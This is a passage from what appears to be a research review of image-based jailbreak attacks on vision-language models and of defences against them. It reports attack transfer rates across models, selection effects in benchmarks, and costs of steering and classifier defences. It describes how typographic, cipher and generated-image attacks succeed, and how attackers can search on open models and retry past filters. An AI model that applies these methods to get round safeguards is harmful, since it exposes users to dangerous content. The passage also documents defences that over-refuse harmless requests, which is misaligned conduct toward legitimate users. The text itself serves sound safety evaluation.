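In MM-SafetyBench's attack, the written phrase accounted for nearly all of the increase in attack success on LLaVA-1.5 in 2023. In the re-run, the generated picture did better than the phrase on all six models, though by only a few requests on Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro. HADES reached 90% on LLaVA-1.5 with all its stages but averaged 13% across the six models.

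Some of the best-of-five figures look odd because 10 of the 30 exactly match the published single-attempt rates. One of these is Qwen3-VL-32B's FigStep rate of 11.3%, although the model's rates for the other four attacks rose by 5 to 16 points with more attempts. Its best-of-five FigStep rate may therefore be too low for a fair comparison. On single attempts, though, the two Qwen models were still 26 points apart on FigStep (11.3% and 37.0%).

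The comparison also lacks a success rate for the same requests sent as plain text. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (*JPRO*, 2025) included that baseline when they re-ran several attacks on six models from 2024 and 2025. The table below gives their success rates, in percent, on the 2,000 requests in RedTeam2K. The last column uses MM-SafetyBench's method of attaching a picture related to the request.

| Model | Plain text | FigStep | Related picture |
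|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.3 | 44.9 | 20.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.8 | 33.5 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.1 | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 21.1 | 34.3 |

Both attacks beat the plain request on every model, which is good evidence that the techniques carry over. The size of the gain varies between models, however. FigStep added 10 points on GPT-4o and 39 on Qwen2.5-VL. A model's vulnerability also depends on the requests used. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable to related pictures on RedTeam2K, but on HarmBench its rate was 17.5%, within the 16% to 24% range of the other five models.

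*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) also compares FigStep with direct requests on two models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, FigStep succeeded 24.4% of the time and direct requests 8.4%. On GPT-5, both succeeded 0.6% of the time. The paper suggests that advanced systems have filters that read text in images. They may, but such a filter isn't needed to explain the GPT-5 result, because GPT-5 refused direct requests just as reliably.

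### Finished pairs on other models

*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) uses one vision-language model to attack another, the source model. The attacking model writes a text prompt and a description of a picture, and an image generator draws the picture. The attacker then revises the prompt and description based on the source model's answer. With MiniGPT-4 in both roles, the attack succeeded on 45 of 100 AdvBench requests at the first attempt, and on 94 when allowed seven separate lines of attack with three rounds each.

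The team then sent pairs made on MiniGPT-4 to three other open models and checked the answers by hand. For comparison, it also tried plain requests and MM-SafetyBench's images, which weren't adapted to any of the models.

| Target | Plain request | MM-SafetyBench | IDEATOR pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (with Llama 2) | 7% | 46% | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 29% | 88% |
| Chameleon | 16% | 22% | 75% |

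The targets rarely comply with plain requests, so ordinary compliance can't explain these results. The pairs did transfer, even to Chameleon, a Meta model that processes text and images together from the start. But the typed text could account for most of that success, because the transfer test doesn't separate its effect from the image's. On MiniGPT-4, attacks that used only adversarial text succeeded 86% of the time, attacks that used only adversarial images 85%, and the combination 94%.

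The three targets were also fairly weak, since unadapted images already succeeded on 22% to 46% of requests. The paper does not specify whether a pair had to succeed on MiniGPT-4 before the team tried it elsewhere, or how many pairs each target received per request. The search could produce up to 21 pairs for one request, so if a target received them all and one success was enough, the reported rate would reflect the best of up to 21 attempts.

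### How selection raises a transfer rate

The same team used IDEATOR to build a benchmark, VLJailbreakBench, this time selecting pairs that had succeeded. For its harder part, the team used Gemini models to attack GPT-4o mini and kept three successful pairs for each request. It then tested these pairs on 11 models. Their success rates included 71.4% on Qwen2-VL, 64.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46.3% on GPT-4o and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

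When retested on GPT-4o mini, the pairs succeeded 72.2% of the time, although each had already worked on that model once. One likely reason is that the model's answers vary, so some pairs had first succeeded by luck. Transfer rates should therefore be compared with 72%, not 100%. The pairs succeeded almost as often on Qwen2-VL as on GPT-4o mini, but their success rate was more than a third lower on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same developer as GPT-4o mini.

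Selection can also make transfer look better than it is. Let p be the chance that a pair works on the source model and q the chance that it works on the target. If researchers try each pair once on the source and keep those that succeed, the expected success rate on the target is

$$\frac{E[pq]}{E[p]}=E[q]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{E[p]}$$

where E is the average over all the pairs and Cov(p, q) is positive when pairs that do well on the source also tend to do well on the target. The first term, E[q], is the rate without selection, and the second is what selection adds.

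For example, suppose half the requests are mild and half are extreme. Pairs for mild requests work 80% of the time on the source and 60% on the target, while pairs for extreme requests work 20% and 10% of the time. If all the pairs are tried on the target, 35% work. If only the pairs that worked on the source are tried, four-fifths of them are for mild requests, and the target's rate rises to 50%. Trying those same pairs on the source again would give 68%.

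In this example, attacks can transfer without the two models sharing any weakness to images, as long as both tend to answer the same mild requests. Researchers can check for this by sending the target model the selected requests as plain text. The comparison of the 11 models doesn't include that baseline.

### Transfer in both directions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether pairs of prompts and images developed against one model also work on others. Their attack, JPRO, uses GPT-4.1 to plan the attack and write the prompts, an image generator to draw the picture, and an editing step to correct it. GPT-4o scores each answer and suggests improvements. JPRO can follow five plans for seven turns each. The team took the most effective pairs from each of four models and sent them to the other three. The last two rows of the table give the rates for JPRO run afresh on each model and for plain text.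 All figures are percentages on RedTeam2K.

| Source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8 | – | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.3 | 39.6 | – | 62.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 47.5 | – |
| Attack run afresh | 61.0 | 65.5 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Plain text | 3.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The finished pairs kept between 61% and 86% of the success of a fresh attack. Because the team selected them, the figures could be too high for requests in general. A rough correction is to assume that it tested only requests already jailbroken on the source, and that all the others would have failed. The lowest of the 12 rates would then be about 28%, still far above the plain-text rates. (If the most effective pairs were only a small part of the successful ones, even this would be too generous.)

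The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. JPRO succeeded on 6.5% of requests to GPT-4o with one plan and one turn, and on 61% with five plans and seven turns. If each transferred pair counts as a single attempt, the pairs' success rate of about 42% on GPT-4o should be compared with the 6.5%. In that case, an attacker could do most of the searching on an open model and send far fewer suspicious requests to the hosted one.

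Zhou and colleagues conclude that pairs from safer source models transfer better, but they base this on averages that cover different targets. The average rate is 49.8% for pairs from GPT-4o and 43.5% for pairs from InternVL2.5. GPT-4o's pairs were not tested on GPT-4o, one of the two hardest targets, while pairs from both open models were tested on GPT-4o and Gemini. On the two targets where pairs from both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL were tested, Qwen's did slightly better, averaging 51.2% compared with 49.5%. InternVL's pairs were still a little weaker than GPT-4o's on shared targets.

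Attack success seems to depend more on the target model than on the model used to make the pairs. Success on GPT-4o varied by only 2.5 points across source models, whereas pairs made on Qwen2.5-VL did 23 points better on InternVL2.5 than on Gemini.

### Newer closed models

Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, made 47,524 image and text pairs on six open models and tried samples of 1,100 per attack on newer closed ones. They used IDEATOR, flowcharts, Yang and colleagues' grid of distracting pictures, and two attacks not yet described here. MML encodes the harmful words in an image and gives the model instructions for recovering them. BAP adapts an image and its accompanying text together. These are the success rates in percent:

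| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | Flowchart | Picture grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 | 30.5 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1 | 37.8 | 84.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 56.2 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6 | 32.6 | 2.8 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7 | 26.1 | 14.6 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4 | 52.6 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 66.2 |

The three Claude models have almost identical average success rates across the five attacks (44%, 43% and 45%), but their results on individual attacks differ widely. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the success rate fell from 56% to 3% for MML and rose from 8% to 44% for BAP. A result for one version can therefore be a poor guide to the next, even within a single product line.

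Some of these changes may come from the service around the model. The team counted empty responses as failures, and the Claude models returned far more of them than the GPT models, probably because of content filters. The average can also depend heavily on the mix of requests. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 43% for MML is an average across categories with rates from under 1% to 94%.

The high rates for flowcharts and picture grids call for some caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 4% of the flowchart requests in the original *FC-Attack* tests, while the Opus models answered 63% to 71% in *PHANTOM*. Different requests and a different judge may explain much of the increase. *PHANTOM* used an automated classifier to judge the answers, and Gallivanone and colleagues warn that much of the harmful content appeared inside longer, otherwise harmless answers. The team also made more of its pairs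 on the source models whose early pairs had transferred best, which would tend to raise the rates for attacks that adapt to the source.

### What predicts success on a new model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, separated several possible causes. They combined 272 harmful purposes with six wordings and five kinds of related image, and presented each instruction once typed and once drawn in an image. They gave all 16,320 combinations to each of 16 models, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

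Models from the same family were not always similarly vulnerable. The average attack success rate was 72% for GLM-4.1V and 78% for GLM-4.6V, but 20% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, a hosted model from the same family. Qwen3-VL-8B was also much safer than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for which the rate was 59%.

Comparing models within a release gives a better idea of the effect of size, though the models may still differ in training. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026), a report on a family of open models, gives MM-SafetyBench scores of 38.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 28.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version (lower is safer). On VLJailbreakBench, the two sizes of Llama 3.2 Vision scored almost the same, at 50.2% for 11 billion parameters and 48.0% for 90 billion. Models of similar size can differ much more. The *Apertus* report gives 18.0% for Gemma 4 12B and 52.1%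 for EuroVLM-9B.

The same model can score very differently on the same benchmark in different studies. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 22.0% on MM-SafetyBench in the *Apertus* report, 34.2% in Tian and colleagues' tests and 6.0% in Wei and colleagues'. Combining results from several papers to rank model families would therefore be misleading.

*MMJailBench* separates reading ability from refusal by also reporting success rates that exclude inputs the models misunderstood. Across all 16 models, typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and drawn ones 40.6%. The models misunderstood 0.4% of the typed instructions and 4.1% of the drawn ones. Excluding those cases, the rates were 50.9% and 42.3%, so misunderstanding explains less than two points of the ten-point gap. The gap varied from under 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 50 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, so the average may not apply to a particular model.

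The wording of the request usually mattered much more than the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rates of the most and least effective wordings were 91 points apart, compared with 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 9 in GPT-5. Using a different kind of related image changed the success rate by at most 11 points in any model. An old attack may therefore fail on a new model because of its typed instruction, even if the image would still work with different wording. Re-running FigStep with its original instruction can't rule this out.

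A model's general willingness to comply helps predict jailbreak success for the safest models. GPT-5 had the lowest success rate in *MMJailBench*, at 2.2%, and refused nearly all direct and FigStep requests in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*. For other models, refusal of plain-text requests is a poor guide. Of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the fewest plain RedTeam2K requests but the most when the requests came with related pictures.

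Safety training probably explains some of the remaining differences, but none of these studies changes only the safety training. Shayegani and colleagues' retraining experiment did, but only for image position, so it doesn't show whether the same training would protect against FigStep or IDEATOR.

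## Defences and what they cost

Developers can retrain a model to refuse in more situations, as Shayegani and colleagues did with different image positions. A service can also defend a model without changing its weights, by controlling how it builds the prompt, checking the input before the model processes it, adjusting the model's activations, or checking the answer before the user sees it.

### Building the prompt

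A host that fills in the chat template itself can keep every uploaded image inside the user's turn. This prevents attackers from swapping the roles or placing an image at the start of the assistant's turn, the position that weakened refusal most consistently in Shayegani and colleagues' tests. The software also has to treat any template markers that users type as ordinary text and, if customers can supply earlier assistant messages, reject images in those messages. These rules have very little effect on ordinary users, few of whom have a reason to put an image in the assistant's turn.

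The host could also enforce a fixed order of image and text within the user's turn. That might protect a model like LLaVA-1.5, which answered many more harmful requests when the image came after the text. But it would scramble messages whose meaning depends on the order, such as three photographs each followed by a different question.

Template control does not stop attacks made with ordinary images and text. Xiao and colleagues used each model's official template in all their tests, and FigStep still succeeded 28.6% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and 31.8% on Gemma-3-12B. The ciphers and riddles in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* also reached the hosted models as ordinary messages.

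### Checking the input

A filter can examine the typed text, the image or both. Text filters can catch some image attacks, because an attacker who attaches a blank or optimised image usually types the harmful request openly. To catch typographic attacks, a filter also has to read the words in the image. It may still miss a request that the attacker has split up, as Gong and colleagues did when they spread FigStep's harmful phrase across three images.

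Checking the text and the image separately fails when neither is harmful alone but the combination is. In one example from SIUO, a collection of such pairs, someone asks for a slogan for a live-streamed challenge to eat everything in a photograph within 24 hours, and the photograph shows an enormous number of burgers.

Xiao and colleagues tested an existing defence, ETA, which evaluates the image and the model's reply, then steers the reply if it finds a risk. ETA cut FigStep's success rate from 28.6% to 9.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 31.8% to 6.8% on Gemma-3-12B. On SIUO, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 68.9% to 55.7% for Gemma but by less than two percentage points for the other three models.

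A filter that checks the image and text together could catch more of these pairs. OpenAI describes a combined check for ChatGPT Images 2.5, alongside a separate check of uploaded images. That product generates pictures, so its safeguards don't show how OpenAI protects models that answer in text. Even a combined check would have to decode a visual cipher to find the request hidden in it.

### Strengthening a weak refusal signal

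Wei and colleagues' defence removes the push towards compliance that an image causes. Two newer methods add a push towards refusal, based on how the model responds to harmful text. All three require access to the model's activations.

D'Incà and colleagues released the first, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), in June 2026. They estimated each model's refusal direction from text alone. When a request arrives with an image, MARS subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images to correct for the mere presence of an image. If the remainder points towards refusal, MARS strengthens it. At the layer it acts on, the rule amounts to

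$$h'=h+\rho\,\hat r\quad\text{if}\quad(h-\mu_{\text{colour}})\cdot\hat r>0$$

and otherwise it leaves the activation h unchanged. Here μ_colour is the average for the coloured images and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The step length ρ is the distance from the input to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text requests and one for answered ones.

Suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and an input sits at (4, 1) after the subtraction, which gives it a score of 3.2 along r̂. If refused requests average (4, 5) and answered ones (−2, −3), the input is nearer to the refused average, which is 4 units away. MARS therefore moves the input 4 units along r̂, raising its score to 7.2. An input with a score of only 0.1 would also get a full step, so a small error in a harmless image's score could cause a refusal.

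The team tested MARS on five models. The first three columns below give refusal rates in percent, without and then with MARS. In the first two, the models had to caption safe or unsafe images. In the third, they received HADES images with a harmless-sounding typed request that referred to the picture. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU, a general test of questions about images.

| Model | Unsafe images | Safe images | HADES | MMMU |
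|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

(For Molmo2 on HADES, another table in the paper gives 92.0% instead of 95.8%.)

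Without any defence, the five models refused between 77% and 97% of the requests with HADES's original, openly harmful text. With MARS, four of the models refused the harmless-sounding requests more often than they had refused the openly harmful ones. For Gemma 3, MARS reversed about three-fifths of the drop in refusals caused by the harmless wording. On unsafe videos with harmless text, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's reached only 11.9%.

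A refusal phrase doesn't guarantee a safe answer, however. A phrase matcher counted 88.3% of InternVL 3.5's answers to the HADES requests as refusals, but Llama Guard rated only 79.8% as safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase and were rated unsafe. Llama Guard may have misjudged some of these. Others may have occurred because MARS steers only the first token the model generates, and a model can start to refuse and then help anyway.

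The increase in refusals of safe images varies widely between models. If a model were asked to caption 10,000 images, 100 of them unsafe, the rates in the table imply that MARS would make Qwen3-VL refuse about 64 more unsafe images and 208 more safe ones. For InternVL 3.5, the figures would be 59 and 970. Some refusals of unsafe images would also be unhelpful, because a content moderator or a blind user might have good reason to want a description.

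With MARS, Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score, although the paper's abstract describes the defence as preserving performance. The other models' scores barely changed, but MMMU doesn't test whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Subtracting the coloured-image average greatly reduced over-refusal. Without that step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%.

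### Transferring safety awareness

Xiao and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, is called safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT). It starts with two sets of harmful requests, one that the model refuses because the text is openly harmful and one that it answers because the danger depends on the image. The difference between their average activations gives a direction:

$$v=\mu_{\text{harmful text, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmful with image, answered}}$$

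The team computed v at many layers and tested the effect of adding it to the activations. They measured refusal as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer starts with a refusal word. They then chose the layer where adding v produced the largest gap between the rise in log-odds for risky requests and the rise for harmless ones. For example, if p rose from 10% to 50% for risky requests and from 1% to 2% for harmless ones, the log-odds would rise by 2.2 and 0.7, a gap of 1.5.

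The best layers came just before those that most directly control refusal. Xiao and colleagues interpret the direction as an awareness of risk rather than a command to refuse. They then trained the direction, but not the model's weights, to keep its effect on 300 risky requests while changing the answers to 217 harmless ones as little as possible. Unlike MARS, SRT therefore needs examples of harmful requests with images.

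The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe, first without SRT and then with it. The last column gives results for a part of the HoliSafe benchmark that pairs harmless text with unsafe images.

| Model | SIUO | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 → 19.8 | 43.1 → 23.1 | 28.6 → 8.2 | 92.5 → 64.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 → 23.4 | 68.7 → 20.1 | 31.8 → 1.0 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
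| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 → 41.3 | 69.6 → 44.6 | 43.0 → 19.6 | 92.2 → 59.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 → 31.1 | 77.9 → 34.6 | 42.8 → 1.4 | 99.8 → 90.7 |

SRT also helped two larger models. On SIUO, the rate fell from 54.5% to 24.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 59.9% to 20.1% for Gemma-3-27B. The HoliSafe rates remained high, partly because they come from a phrase matcher, which can count warnings as unsafe answers.

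On VLSBench, which also pairs harmless text with unsafe images, SRT lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 34.1% to 1.5%. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the 300 risky training requests came from VLSBench. But training on SIUO instead still lowered the rate to 3.2%, so the improvement did not come only from learning the features of VLSBench.

The gains in safety didn't come only from blanket refusals. On SIUO, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 33.7% to 61.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Scores on general tests changed little, although the harmless training requests came from one of those tests, MM-Vet.

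The paper doesn't report how often SRT makes a model refuse harmless requests, but one of its examples of success suggests that this happens. Someone asks for tips on swapping the components of an object, which the image shows to be a pistol. With SRT, the model refuses and adds that it won't help even with maintenance, so it would also refuse a lawful gun owner who asked the same question.

Gemma-3-12B showed a clear trade-off between safety and general ability. The untrained direction lowered the unsafe rate on SIUO to 11.4%, but the model's score on MME, a test of basic visual skills, fell from 2,111 to 2,002. Training the direction raised the MME score to 2,084 but also raised the unsafe rate to 23.4%.

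### What steering may miss

Both methods assume that the model already refuses harmful text. D'Incà and colleagues tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests they used to find its refusal direction. MARS still raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate on HADES by 32 percentage points, so even a weak refusal signal was useful.

Neither team optimised an image against its own defence, so these results don't show how well either defence would resist an attacker who knows about it. MARS may also work poorly against visual ciphers and riddles, because it decides whether to act before the model has worked through the puzzle.

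Steering can also make a model less safe when it removes an image's influence. Xiao and colleagues tested an earlier defence by Zou and colleagues, which moves a model's activations back towards those produced by the text alone. On HoliSafe pairs in which the text and image were each harmless on their own, the defence raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 56.7% to 86.5%, though it hardly changed the other three models' rates. A plausible reason for the increase is that the defence discarded information from the image that revealed the danger.

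### Checking the answer

An output filter that checks only the model's answer will treat identical answers the same way, however the attacker encoded the request. Typographic images, visual ciphers and optimised images look nothing alike, but each is useful to an attacker only if the model writes a harmful answer.

The test in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* supports this argument. The team ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters, on answers from the paper's visual cipher attack. The guard flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals. But the team tested it only on the cipher attack, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for ordinary harmless answers. Refusals are a poor substitute for those answers because they contain little that could look dangerous.

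Even a good filter gives less protection when an attacker can retry. Gemini 3 Flash fully complied with the visual cipher on 90.6% of first attempts. If a filter caught nine in ten of those answers, about 9% of attempts would still succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. The service can reduce this risk by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

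ECSO, another defence that D'Incà and colleagues tested, prompts the model to check its own answer without seeing the image and to write a new one if the first was unsafe. On HADES, it raised Molmo2's refusal rate from 17.2% to 73.2% but left those of Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 almost unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the missing image, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Molmo2 didn't see the image during the check either. The models may differ in how well they detect their own harmful answers.

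### Constitutional Classifiers

The best published evidence on the drawbacks of filters in a live service comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on synthetic conversations based on written rules. The first version used one filter for the request and another for the answer. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that this version increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

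Attackers got around the answer filter by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate request and answer filters with one that reads the request together with the answer so far. The combined filter also helped against requests split into pieces and scattered through harmless material, because the model often put the pieces together as it answered.

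In the final version, a simple classifier first reads activations the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The team compared four designs and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
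|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Combined filter | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation check, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial. This figure includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the rate of mistaken ones. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic.

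The final design had a lower rate of serious jailbreaks than the first, but the team found so few that this is weak evidence that it is also harder to jailbreak. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7. If the number varied only by chance, there would have been one or none about 12% of the time. The final design's large reduction in computation is much clearer.

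These low refusal rates apply to filters for a narrow set of weapons topics. Filters that also covered fraud, harassment and misinformation would probably refuse more requests. Averages over all traffic can also hide higher refusal rates for some users. When tested separately, the activation check flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier did, so biologists and chemists may see more mistaken refusals than most people.

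The main paper gives no results for image inputs. A filter that processes only the text of a conversation could miss an answer whose meaning depends on the image. For example, Gatys and Palaskar found that models refused far less often when they could reply by marking a point on an image. A text filter would receive only the coordinates, but it would also need the image and the request to detect the harm.

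### Developers' own tests

OpenAI claims in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, while refusing fewer harmless ones. This overall claim doesn't show how well Astra resists image jailbreaks, or whether OpenAI tested different image positions, blank images or attacks developed using other models.

A single success rate for image attacks is not enough to judge a defence. Tests need plain-text and blank-image baselines, both orders of image and text, and finished attack images made on other models. They should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests with the same images attached, because a model can score well on every attack by refusing every request that includes an image.
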